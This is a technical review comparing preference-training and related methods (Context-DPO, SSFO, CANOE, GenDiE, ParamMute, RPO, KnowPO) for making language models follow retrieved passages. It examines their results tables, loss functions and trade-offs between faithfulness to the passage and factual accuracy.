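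Chained questions remained hard. After training, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer to 54.3% of MR questions and the original answer to 11.3%. The remaining 34.4% of its responses matched neither, up from 27.8% before training. So for this model and task, a rise in other wrong answers offset part of the drop in original answers. Training a model to prefer the passage does not by itself enable it to connect several facts in the passage.

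Bi and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model to reproduce the faithful responses, without any rejected ones. This had almost no effect, with Qwen2 7B moving from 24.0 to 24.8 on QA. They conclude that models learn to follow the passage from the contrast between the two responses. That is plausible, but in 2021 Longpre and colleagues sharply reduced T5's reliance on memory just by adding passages with swapped names to its training data. The near-zero result may therefore be partly due to how Bi and colleagues set up the comparison.

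Prompting was a stronger baseline. One prompt presents the passage as a statement by a person named Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. With this prompt, Llama 2 7B without Context-DPO training scored 52.0 on MR and 50.7 on MC, within about two points of the trained model. On Qwen2 7B, the trained model scored 16 to 24 points higher than the prompted one on all three tasks.

The training and test material may also overlap, since Bi and colleagues do not describe how they divided ConFiQA between the two. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* split ConFiQA into training and test sets and reran Context-DPO on three newer models, counting only exact matches with the passage's answer.

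| Model | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 → 76.7 | 41.3 → 66.9 | 22.5 → 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44.0 → 52.7 | 21.5 → 31.9 | 12.5 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.2 → 63.9 | 55.1 → 55.0 | 50.2 → 50.1 |

The gains on Llama 3.1 are large, so the original result was not just an effect of testing on familiar items. Mistral improved less, and Qwen3 did not improve at all. Qwen3's scores on two other test sets also barely moved, which suggests that this training run hardly changed the model, rather than that Qwen3 is hard to train this way. Other training methods in the same comparison raised its QA score above 83. The comparison also comes from researchers presenting a competing method, who had less reason to tune Context-DPO carefully.

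Context-DPO's results are weaker on those other test sets. On *FaithEval*, training raised Llama 3.1's score only from 53.1 to 53.7 and lowered Mistral's from 37.7 to 31.8. On a version of the SQuAD reading test with altered facts, Llama 3.1 scored 46.0 before training and 45.8 after it.

### Natural Questions and MQuAKE

In the original study, the habit of following the passage did carry over to other data. On Natural Questions with swapped answers, the share of responses containing the substituted answer rose from 50.8% to 88.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 54.8% to 92.5% for Qwen2 7B. The four trained models averaged 93.6%.

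Bi and colleagues used a looser count here, which credits a response for containing the substitute even if the original answer also appears. This count shows a drop in responses containing both answers, which $P_c$ does not show. Before training, 60.7% of Llama 3 8B's responses contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the original, so at least 30.2% contained both. After training, 98.4% contained the substitute and only 8.5% contained the original, so responses that gave both answers, whether out of confusion or to point out a disagreement, had become rare.

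Each MQuAKE item pairs a multi-step question with a one-sentence edit to the facts. One question asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The edit makes her husband, Jared Kushner, a Canadian citizen, so the expected answer is "Ottawa". Bi and colleagues put one, three or five worked examples in the prompt before each question.

| Model | One example | Five examples |
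|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67.3 → 72.6 | 74.5 → 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8 → 71.3 | 67.9 → 82.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6 → 74.2 | 58.4 → 82.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.0 → 74.4 | 71.3 → 81.8 |

This is some of the best evidence for the method. "Ottawa" does not appear in the edit, so a model that had only learned to copy names from its input would fail. The trained models accepted the false fact and still used their stored knowledge for the part the edit did not change.

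Bi and colleagues used 2,000 MQuAKE items to examine the token probabilities behind these answers. Their algorithm skips tokens that the edited and stored answers share and records the score of the first token found only in the edited answer. If the edited answer is "United States" and the stored one is "United Kingdom", it skips "United" and records the score of "States". Training raised the average score of these tokens by 16.8 to 21.0 points on a percentage scale, and they ranked first among the model's candidate tokens more often. Bi and colleagues describe this as the mechanism behind the improvement, but it mostly confirms, at the level of single tokens, that DPO had the effect its loss is designed to produce. It doesn't explain what determines which source the model uses.

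### The claim of no harm

Bi and colleagues had reason to worry that training a model to follow its context might make it less truthful. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, had found that making a model more truthful could make it worse at accepting new facts from its input. The paper tested methods that make a model's own knowledge more accurate by adjusting its internal values or token scores as it writes. One of them, TruthX, raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%, but the model's accuracy on MQuAKE, with three worked examples, fell from 68.5% to 26.7%.

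The Context-DPO evaluation includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer by repeating common misconceptions. The model chooses among true and false answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which it ranks the best true answer first. MC2 is the share of probability it puts on true answers. MC3 is the share of true answers it ranks above every false one.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
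|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.90 → 31.72 | 50.29 → 48.13 | 24.04 → 23.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.76 → 41.37 | 59.36 → 59.80 | 31.79 → 30.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.69 → 52.67 | 69.92 → 68.05 | 39.50 → 38.93 |
| Qwen2 7B | 42.84 → 42.98 | 61.11 → 61.79 | 32.74 → 32.54 |

Bi and colleagues report that scores moved by no more than 1% on average, and conclude that faithfulness improved without a loss elsewhere. That average is correct across the four models, but Llama 2 and Mistral each lost more than a point on average, and MC3 fell slightly for all four. These changes are small, and differences in how researchers run the test can outweigh them, since the untrained Llama 2 7B scored four to five points lower here than in the earlier work.

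The larger problem is that TruthfulQA supplied no passage, whereas every Context-DPO training prompt contained one. A model could learn to follow any passage it is given and still score the same on TruthfulQA, so the result doesn't show how it answers when the passage is wrong. ConFiQA does test this, since all its passages contain false facts. On its QA task, Qwen2 7B gave the true answer 43.3% of the time before training and 11.6% after. By Context-DPO's standard, this drop is a success, because the method trains models to follow the passage.

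TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, while ConFiQA's edits concern nationalities, authors and capitals. Asking the trained models ConFiQA's questions without a passage would have shown more directly whether they could still answer that Bobby Moore was English.

The published case studies show another change that TruthfulQA could not measure. Before Context-DPO, Llama 3 8B read a passage that credits *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura and was asked who wrote the book. It answered J.R.R. Tolkien, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After Context-DPO, it named Nakamura without comment. Bi and colleagues classify the first answer as stubborn, although it is true and alerts the reader to the error in the passage.

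Other evidence weakens the general claim of no harm. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning on questions that mix false premises with stored facts taught models shortcuts or degraded their knowledge. Pretraining on counterfactual data improved this kind of reasoning but could hurt performance on factual tasks. These experiments did not use Context-DPO, and some used a small artificial setting, so they show a risk but do not establish that Context-DPO causes such harm.

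### Ordinary retrieval

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated Context-DPO in typical RAG use, though they expect it to help there. But their training data differs from ordinary retrieval results. Every ConFiQA passage contains an answer to the question, while about half of the search results that Hagström and colleagues collected were inconclusive.

A model trained only on passages that contain the answer gets no practice in declining. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 39 models they tested answered too readily when key information was missing. When they trained models themselves, adding more examples of answering improved the answers but made this fault worse, while adding more examples of declining led models to refuse questions whose answers were in the passage. They trained with GRPO rather than DPO, so they did not test whether Context-DPO has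 the same effect.

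## Other ways to train a model to follow its passages

Context-DPO needs edited facts with two responses written for each, one that follows the passage and one that relies on stored knowledge. Several methods from 2025 pursue the same goal without prewritten pairs. SSFO takes both responses from the model itself. CANOE scores responses that the model generates. GenDiE works on one sentence at a time, and ParamMute switches off parts of the network that seem to supply stored facts.

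### SSFO: pairs from the model's own answers

In *SSFO*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a model each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once without. They label the answer given with the passage as preferred and the other as rejected, then run DPO with the question and passage as the prompt for both. The method needs no human labels, reference answers or stronger model, and a few hundred questions are enough.

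What a model learns from a preference pair depends on whether the retrieved passage or the model's stored knowledge was right. The table again uses the question of who is president of Peru in late summer 2026.

| Case | With passage (preferred) | Without passage (rejected) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated memory, current news report | Fujimori | Boluarte | Corrects a false answer |
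| Current memory, outdated profile | Jerí | Fujimori | Replaces a true answer with a false one |
| Current memory, current news report | Fujimori | Fujimori | None |
| Outdated memory, and the model ignores the report | Boluarte | Boluarte | None |

In the last two rows, the responses are identical, so the loss stays at 0.693 whatever probability the model gives them. With SSFO, the model therefore learns only from questions where the passage already changed its answer.

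In the second row, the answer given without the passage was correct. DPO treats this pair like the first because it doesn't check either answer against the facts, so the model learns to give up a correct answer when a passage contradicts it. If most training passages are accurate, few pairs will look like this, but the pairs with accurate passages also train the model to prefer the passage over its own answer. With longer answers, training can also make the model less likely to include true details that the passage leaves out.

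The preferred responses have flaws too, since a model with a passage in front of it may still mix in stored facts. Tang and colleagues explain why training on them helps anyway through an effect called likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely while the gap between them widens. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −2.0 to −2.5 and that of the rejected one from −3.0 to −7.0 (invented figures). The changes differ by 3.5, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss falls to 0.160, even though the preferred response has become less likely. The lost probability must go to other wordings. Their analysis approximates how the probability of any token $z$ changes during training:

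$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(z\mid x,c) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_{\text{passage}} - W_{\text{memory}}\rangle$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the passage, and $W_z$ is the vector the model uses to score token $z$ as the next token. The other two vectors belong to the tokens the model would probably write with the passage and from memory. Tokens that resemble the passage's answer gain probability, and tokens that resemble the stored answer lose it. Passage-based tokens are expected to follow this pattern, and Tang and colleagues checked this on MemoTrap, a test that asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings. Asked to end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with the word "right", a model tends to write "yourself". After training, the requested endings became more likely and the memorized ones less likely. But MemoTrap sets memory against an instruction, so it gives little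 evidence about how a model decides whether to believe a document.

A variant, SSFO-λ, multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a number above 1 to strengthen this effect. Raising that number from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the score on Natural Questions with swapped answers only from 81.2% to 82.5%. SSFO-λ improved faithfulness scores by an average of 12% on Llama 3 and 27% on Mistral.

### CANOE: rules that score the answer

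CANOE, from Si and colleagues, uses counterfactual passages but no preference pairs. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, had GPT-4o write passages and questions based on them, and kept 10,000 items.

| Task | Items | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find an answer that the passage states |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | Connect two to four facts |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Find the answer among passages from up to three different items, in random order |
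| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Give the passage's answer, which is false |

The "inconsistent" passages come from unrelated questions, so they mostly give practice in ignoring irrelevant text. As in ConFiQA, every item contains its answer.

The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. For each question it produces seven such responses. Three rules each give a response 1 point or 0, and a variant of GRPO makes the higher-scoring responses more likely:

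- The accuracy reward checks whether the short answer matches the expected one word for word.
- The proxy reward replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns the point if it leads the model to the expected short answer.
- The format reward checks that the three parts carry the right tags.

Suppose a model is asked which country Super Mario comes from, and the passage has been edited to give France. A well-formatted response with "France" in both answers earns 3 points, and one with "Japan" in both earns 1, for its format. A long answer could mention that Mario is really Japanese and still earn full marks, but no rule rewards this. The proxy reward also doesn't penalize invented details, as long as the response gives the right answer.

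When trained with the accuracy reward alone, the model began copying fragments of the passage regardless of the task. It summarized an article about a struggling comedy club as "Comedy clubs".

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. For the question-answering tests, the figure is the percentage of responses that contain or choose the expected answer. For the last three, it is the percentage of responses in which an automatic checker found every statement supported by the source text.

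| Test | Type of passage or task | Before training | Context-DPO | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | False | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | False | 45.2 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| *FaithEval*, counterfactual | False | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FiQA (ConFiQA with true facts) | True | 59.3 | 59.5 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| HotpotQA | Search results | 18.2 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
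| Natural Questions | Search results | 40.3 | 37.8 | 46.9 | 55.0 |
| TriviaQA | Search results | 60.2 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| WebQSP | Search results | 60.4 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| XSum | News summaries | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge | Text simplification | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| CLAPNQ | Long answers | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE improved every score. Si and colleagues report that it beats GPT-4o overall, but in these results it leads on only four of the eleven tests, and three of those count a true answer as an error. When they scored CANOE's long answers instead of its short ones, it also passed GPT-4o on the four search-based tests. That comparison favors CANOE, because GPT-4o was told to answer in a few words and a longer answer is more likely to contain the right name.

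The largest gains also come from tests close to the training data. CANOE's training facts come from the same most-visited Wikipedia pages and the same 41 relations as ConFiQA and FiQA, so its scores on the search results are a better guide to ordinary use.

Counterfactual passages account for a smaller share of the improvement than of the training data. On the question-answering tests, average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 73.1% with the full training set, and to 67.8% when the researchers replaced the 5,000 counterfactual items with factual ones. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from practice in reading, without any false passages.

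### GenDiE: judging sentence by sentence

A long answer can be faithful in one sentence and invented in the next, and a single label for the whole answer hides the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, therefore train on individual sentences. Their method, GenDiE, starts from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with paragraph-long human answers, and runs as a loop:

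1. For each sentence in a human answer, the model writes a competing sentence from the question and the preceding sentences, without seeing the passages. A filter tries to remove pairs in which the competitor is just as good.
2. The model trains to prefer the human sentence.
3. The updated model answers the questions itself, now with the passages, and tries three versions of every next sentence. The versions branch into a tree of possible answers.
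4. The researchers pick the branch that best matches the reference answer. The model then scores each sentence on it against the alternatives at the same point, and any pair in which the chosen sentence scores higher becomes training data.
5. The model trains on the new pairs, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. Li and colleagues trained for three rounds in total.

Training maximizes the following sum over pairs:

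$$\log P(a) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(a)}{1-P(a)} - \log\frac{P(a')}{1-P(a')}\right)$$

$P(a)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the better sentence $a$, given the question, passages and earlier sentences. $P(a')$ is the same for the worse sentence, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If $P(a)$ is 0.6 and $P(a')$ is 0.3, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, their ratio is 3.5, and the second logarithm is −0.25. Unlike DPO, this objective needs no reference model.

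The score in step 4 is $\log P(a)$. It measures how likely the model is to write a sentence given the passages, so a sentence the model confidently recalls from training could also score well. But the score worked about as well as an outside judge. When Li and colleagues used a separate fact-checking model for one round, support for the ASQA answers was 73.8, compared with 73.1 using the model's own scores.

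The trained model can also use its scores while answering, by drafting several candidates for the next sentence and keeping the one that scores highest. The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained only on ASQA. "Support" is AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the passages back up an answer.

| Version | ASQA: support | ASQA: expected facts included (%) | ConFiQA: support | ConFiQA: passage's answer given (%) |
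|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| GenDiE on whole answers | 64.5 | 43.1 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| GenDiE on sentences | 73.9 | 43.6 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| GenDiE on sentences, choosing among drafts | 84.9 | 45.8 | 80.7 | 84.6 |

Working sentence by sentence clearly helped with long answers. On ConFiQA, where the answer is a single name, the whole-answer version gave the passage's answer more often than the sentence-level version until the drafting step was added, and that step makes each answer slower to produce. On ASQA, support rose by almost 20 points, but the share of expected facts rose by only 4. Much of the gain in support came from leaving out unsupported material. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the whole-answer version gave the release date and then called the phone a "game-changer", a description that was not in the passages. The sentence-level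 version added only the date and place of the announcement, both from the passages.

### ParamMute: switching off stored knowledge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, intervene inside the network. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, a block that earlier research identified as a main store of facts. For a token with internal representation $x$, it computes

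$$\text{FFN}(x) = \lambda\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ is a stored vector and $a_j$ measures how strongly the input activates it. Normally $\lambda$ is 1. ParamMute sets it to 0 in eight layers, which removes those blocks' contribution completely.

To find the layers, Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a passage and kept the answer if it came up at least three times. Two other models judged whether a real passage supported or contradicted it. For each layer, the researchers measured the share of $a_j$ values above zero, and they ranked the layers by how much higher this share was for contradicted answers than for supported ones. The top layers are in the middle-to-late part of the network. Switching them off made contradicted answers less likely, which suggests that these layers help produce them.

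Preference training follows, but it is not DPO. Alongside ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer $y^*$, the model minimizes

$$\big[\gamma - \log P(y^*\mid q,c) + \log P(y^*\mid q)\big]_+$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ the passage, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. Both terms concern the same correct answer, with and without the passage, and the loss disappears once the first log-probability exceeds the second by $\gamma$, which grows from 1 to 5 during training. If they are −1 and −3 and $\gamma$ is 5, the loss is 3. Training can remove it by lowering the second value to −6, which makes the true answer less likely when no passage is present.

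The main test, CoFaithfulQA, uses questions from six datasets for which the passage is right and the model's stored answer is wrong. On average, the untrained model gave the passage's answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% with ParamMute. A version of Context-DPO trained on pairs from real conflicts reached 65.6%. DDR, which uses DPO to favor the most accurate of several sampled answers, also reached 69.5% but gave the stored answer slightly more often than ParamMute (6.9% against 6.2%).

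Switching off layers added little to the effect of training. With the layers left on, the trained model gave the passage's answer just as often (69.5% of responses) and the stored answer in 7.0% of responses. In 11 of the 50 errors that the researchers examined, the model still gave a remembered answer.

### False passages and missing passages

All four methods were tested on false passages, but mostly with tests such as ConFiQA and swapped-name Natural Questions, where a model succeeds by repeating the false claim. CoFaithfulQA has the opposite limitation, because its passages are correct and following them is always best. Huang and colleagues also added two search results to each question, but kept the correct passage among them.

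CANOE's four search-based tests come closest to penalizing a model for following a wrong passage, because they score answers against the truth and the search results may be noisy or lack the answer. Average accuracy for Llama 3 8B rose by 6.9 points, which is encouraging, but the average does not separate out the questions with misleading passages. GenDiE cautions that better faithfulness does not guarantee factual correctness.

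Si and colleagues gave the models *FaithEval*'s questions without passages, a kind of check missing from Context-DPO's evaluation, and found that CANOE had kept its accuracy. These are common-sense science questions, however, so a model could answer them well and still have lost less familiar facts. SSFO's models kept their general ability to follow instructions, but that is a different skill from recalling facts. GenDiE's two benchmarks supply passages with every question, so they cannot show whether training caused a model to lose stored knowledge.

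The damage is clearest with ParamMute. The table gives scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA) and conversational questions (CoQA), with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 29.2 | 50.9 |
| ParamMute, layers off ($\lambda = 0$) | 9.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 |
| ParamMute, layers at half strength ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 54.4 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
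| ParamMute, layers restored ($\lambda = 1$) | 63.7 | 30.6 | 57.5 |

The collapse in mathematics scores suggests that the eight layers do more than store facts. Switching the layers back on restores the scores, so an operator could switch them off only for questions that come with passages. This requires knowing in advance which questions those are, and it does not protect against wrong passages.

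## The case for the correct answer: preference pairs drawn from conflicts

Someone who asks who the president of Peru is wants the right name and cares little whether the model read it in a passage or remembered it from training. On this view, preference training should reward the correct answer whichever source it comes from. *RPO* (Yan and Ling, 2025) turned this argument into a training method, Retrieval Preference Optimization.

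The argument is strongest for questions with one checkable answer and for collections that nobody has vetted, such as the open web. It is weaker when an operator wants the model to report what the operator's documents say, because a model that answers from memory instead has failed at that job even if its answer is correct.

Developers can also aim for correct answers by adding a separate check. CRAG evaluates the retrieved passages first and corrects poor ones with a web search, while Self-RAG generates several answers and selects the best. Yan and Ling count six calls to a model or other service per question for CRAG and two to eleven for Self-RAG. They also argue that removing passages leaves the generator with less information and makes it depend on the checker. RPO instead trains the generator to evaluate the passages as it writes, which takes one call.

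### How RPO builds its pairs

RPO trains on questions where the passages make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model answers each question in Natural Questions twice, once from memory and once with retrieved passages.
2. The researchers compare both answers with the reference answer and keep the question only if exactly one is correct. When the correct answer is the one given with passages, the reference answer must also appear in those passages.
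3. They fine-tune the model on the questions they kept.
4. The fine-tuned model answers the questions twice again, and the researchers filter them in the same way. The correct answer in each remaining pair becomes the preferred response and the wrong one becomes the rejected response.
5. They train the model on these pairs with the RPO loss.

Step 4 is needed because fine-tuning changes which questions the model gets right. However, both rounds use the same questions, so the model may have memorized some answers by the second round.

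SSFO also compares answers given with and without passages, but always prefers the one given with them. The two methods differ on the Peruvian question when it is asked in late summer 2026.

| Answer with passage | Answer from memory | SSFO prefers | RPO prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori | Boluarte | Fujimori | Fujimori |
| Jerí | Fujimori | Jerí | Fujimori |
| Jerí | Boluarte | Jerí | Neither (question dropped) |
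| Fujimori | Fujimori | Neither (identical answers) | Neither (question dropped) |

In the second row, a model with current knowledge has answered incorrectly because it followed an outdated profile. SSFO trains the model to repeat the mistake, while RPO trains it to keep its own answer.

### The loss and the change of sign

RPO adds one term to the DPO loss. With $\Delta(y)$ again standing for the change in a response's log-probability since preference training began, the loss is

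$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] \pm \beta\rho\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the retrieved text and $|D|$ is its length. The prompt for both responses contains the question and the passages. The new quantity, $\rho$, measures how much more likely the model has become to write the retrieved text after seeing the question, averaged over the length of the text. Without the averaging, a long passage would outweigh a short answer.

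The sign is plus when the preferred answer is the one given with passages and minus when it is the one from memory. Yan and Ling count the passages as part of the system's output when they define the reward, so the reward for an answer with passages includes $\beta\rho$ (before averaging), while an answer from memory has no passages to reward. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred one's leaves $+\beta\rho$ in the first case and $-\beta\rho$ in the second.

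The sign can be wrong if the model misreads a good passage. For example, a model with current knowledge might answer "Fujimori" from memory, then read an accurate report that also mentions Boluarte and answer "Boluarte". RPO correctly prefers "Fujimori", but it gives the accurate report a minus sign. Yan and Ling assume that when passages turn a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the passages.

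### Three objections to plain DPO

Yan and Ling argue that ordinary DPO is poorly suited to retrieval, first because it penalizes drift from the reference model. If the reference model relies too heavily on passages, the penalty pulls the trained model back toward doing the same. This is true, but RPO has the same problem because it uses the same kind of reference model and the same $\beta$. Context-DPO's results also show that DPO can substantially change which source a model follows, at least when the shift is toward the passage.

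Their next objection concerns the partition function, $Z$, the normalizing constant that cancels in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO because both responses have the same prompt. If one prompt is the question alone and the other adds the passages, $\beta\log Z(q)$ and $\beta\log Z(q,D)$ remain, and these are generally different and impractical to calculate. The algebra is correct, but the objection applies only when the prompts differ. Context-DPO and SSFO put the same passages in the prompt for both responses, so $Z$ cancels.

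Even with different prompts, the leftover does less damage than the objection suggests. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, found the same problem in methods that train a model by showing it two different images. They worked out that the leftover is a constant that does not depend on the weights being trained, so it changes how much each pair counts but not the direction it pushes the model. For example, if the number inside $\sigma$ is 1.0 and the leftover is 0.5, the weight on the pair falls from 0.27 to 0.18. Liu and colleagues argue that ignoring the leftover still hurts, because the model then gives too much attention to uninformative images and too little to complex ones. They instead compare two responses to the same image, which makes the constants cancel.

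The last objection is that putting both answers under the same prompt makes the pair artificial. The model gave its stored answer without passages and might almost never give it with them. If the passage's answer starts out far more likely, training may not close the gap. Yan and Ling's proof of this assumes that training can change the log-probability of any response by at most a small amount. DPO sets no such limit, because it penalizes the average drift across responses.

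This objection still has some merit. Suppose that, with the passage in the prompt, the log-probability of the wrong passage-based answer is −1 and that of the correct stored answer is −9 (invented figures). The stored answer becomes more likely only when training has raised its log-probability, relative to the wrong answer's, by more than 8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on the pair at a relative gain of 8 is $\sigma(-0.5 \times 8) \approx 0.018$, so the pair has almost stopped affecting training before the model changes its answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.31, so a smaller $\beta$ would help. RPO also scores the stored answer with the passages in the prompt, so the objection applies to it as much as to DPO.

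### What the retrieval term can change

The retrieval term does not depend on which answer the model gives. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the best model stays the same when the reward gains an amount that depends only on the prompt. Similarly, both answers in RPO's loss come with the same passages, so by the reward formula both should include the same $\beta\rho$, which would cancel and leave ordinary DPO. The plus or minus sign makes sense only if one of the answers had no passages.

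In practice the term can still affect training, in two ways. It changes the weight on each pair, as in this example with invented figures, where $\beta = 0.5$, the two answers' changes differ by 2.0 and $\rho$ is 0.2:

| Version | Number inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no retrieval term | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| RPO, passage-based answer preferred | 1.1 | 0.287 | 0.25 |
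| RPO, stored answer preferred | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.29 |

In this respect it resembles *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), which requires the preferred response to gain more when it is much better than the rejected one. That paper's offset comes from reward scores for the two responses, whereas $\rho$ comes from the model being trained and changes with its weights.

Because $\rho$ depends on the weights, it also trains the model directly, making the text of passages that led to a correct answer more likely and that of passages that led to a wrong one less likely. The model doesn't write passages when it answers questions, so any benefit must be indirect. Perhaps learning to predict useful passages also helps the model recognize them, but this is a guess. Yan and Ling removed the whole term in one experiment, which cannot separate this effect from the change in weights.

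Yan and Ling describe the term as an implicit measure of passage relevance. At the start of preference training, though, the model is identical to the reference model, so $\rho$ is zero for every passage, relevant or not. The information about which passages helped comes from the sign, which the reference answers determine.

### Results on four question sets

Yan and Ling tested RPO on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and RGB, a benchmark built from recent news. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fine-tuning row uses only the questions from step 2, and the DPO row adds DPO training.

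| Method | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | | |
| Standard RAG | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| CRAG (part of the test set) | 54.9 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 92.0 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 42.4 | 68.9 | 92.6 |
| RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |
| **Llama 3 8B Instruct** | | | | |
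| Standard RAG | 59.0 | 41.3 | 65.8 | 96.3 |
| InstructRAG, another fine-tuning method | 65.0 | 46.7 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Self-RAG (figures from an earlier paper) | 55.8 | 42.8 | 71.4 | – |
| RPO | 65.4 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 100.0 |

The paper's summary reports that RPO beats standard RAG by 4–10%. This matches the gains on Llama 3, which range from 3.7 to 10.6 percentage points. On Llama 2 they range from 5.1 to 23.3 points, with the largest on Natural Questions, the only dataset used for training. However, on TriviaQA with Llama 2, RPO scored 11.3 points lower than Self-RAG and 2.0 points lower than CRAG, though both of those methods take more computation.

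These tests measure correctness with real search results, so they fit the method's aim better than ConFiQA would. Averaged over the four datasets, Llama 2 gained 10.3 points over standard RAG with RPO and 7.6 with fine-tuning and DPO, so RPO's new retrieval term accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. The term had its largest effect on TriviaQA, where DPO had lowered the score. There is no DPO result for Llama 3, so the term's effect on that model is unknown.

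The choice of training questions also mattered. Llama 2 scored 91.6% on RGB with no training, but 80.0% after the researchers fine-tuned it on all questions instead of only the conflicts. The fine-tuned model also scored below the untrained one on PopQA and TriviaQA. Yan and Ling take this as a sign that models can already judge passages and that training only brings out the ability. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on all questions taught the model habits specific to Natural Questions, the only dataset where it did better than the untrained model (38.2% against 36.0%).

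They also tested Llama 2 on PopQA with passages that contained only incorrect information, the case where relying on stored knowledge matters most.

| Method | Correct answers with only wrong passages (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 19.3 |
| RPO | 23.5 |

DPO barely improved on standard RAG here, even though its labels favored the correct answer. This is some practical evidence that DPO is poor at training a model to override its passages, despite the weaknesses in the mathematical argument for that claim. RPO did better, but it still answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. Many of those errors may be unavoidable, because a model of this size probably never learned the relevant facts about such obscure subjects.

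The mix of pairs could also explain DPO's weak result. RPO keeps every conflict that passes its filter and does not balance those that favor the passage against those that favor memory. If the search usually finds the right answer, most pairs will teach the model to trust its passages.

### KnowPO: ignoring useful passages and using useless ones

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, deliberately balance their preference pairs. They describe two errors in retrieval-augmented models. In contextual ignorance, the model disregards a passage that contains an answer and relies on its memory. In contextual overinclusion, it builds an answer from text that does not answer the question. Training against only one of these errors tends to worsen the other. For example, a model that learns to use its passages may also start using irrelevant ones.

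In their example, the question is who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model's stored answer is Joe Biden. One context includes a passage saying that Biden has withdrawn and Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, with Mark Kelly among her possible running mates. The other is about the 1968 election, when Hubert Humphrey replaced Lyndon Johnson.

| Context | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Error in the rejected answer |
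|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election | Harris | Biden | Contextual ignorance |
| 2024 election | Harris | Kelly | Contextual overinclusion |
| 1968 election | Biden | Humphrey | Contextual overinclusion |

In the last row, the preferred answer is false. Zhang and colleagues want the model to fall back on its own knowledge when the passages are irrelevant, even if that knowledge is wrong. Some of their relevant passages are counterfactual, so they also reward false answers drawn from those. KnowPO rewards choosing a source by its relevance, and only RPO rewards answers for being true. A model trained with KnowPO should ignore an irrelevant page, but it also learns to accept a planted page that answers the question. The two goals lead to the same answer when the relevant passages are accurate and the model's own knowledge is correct.

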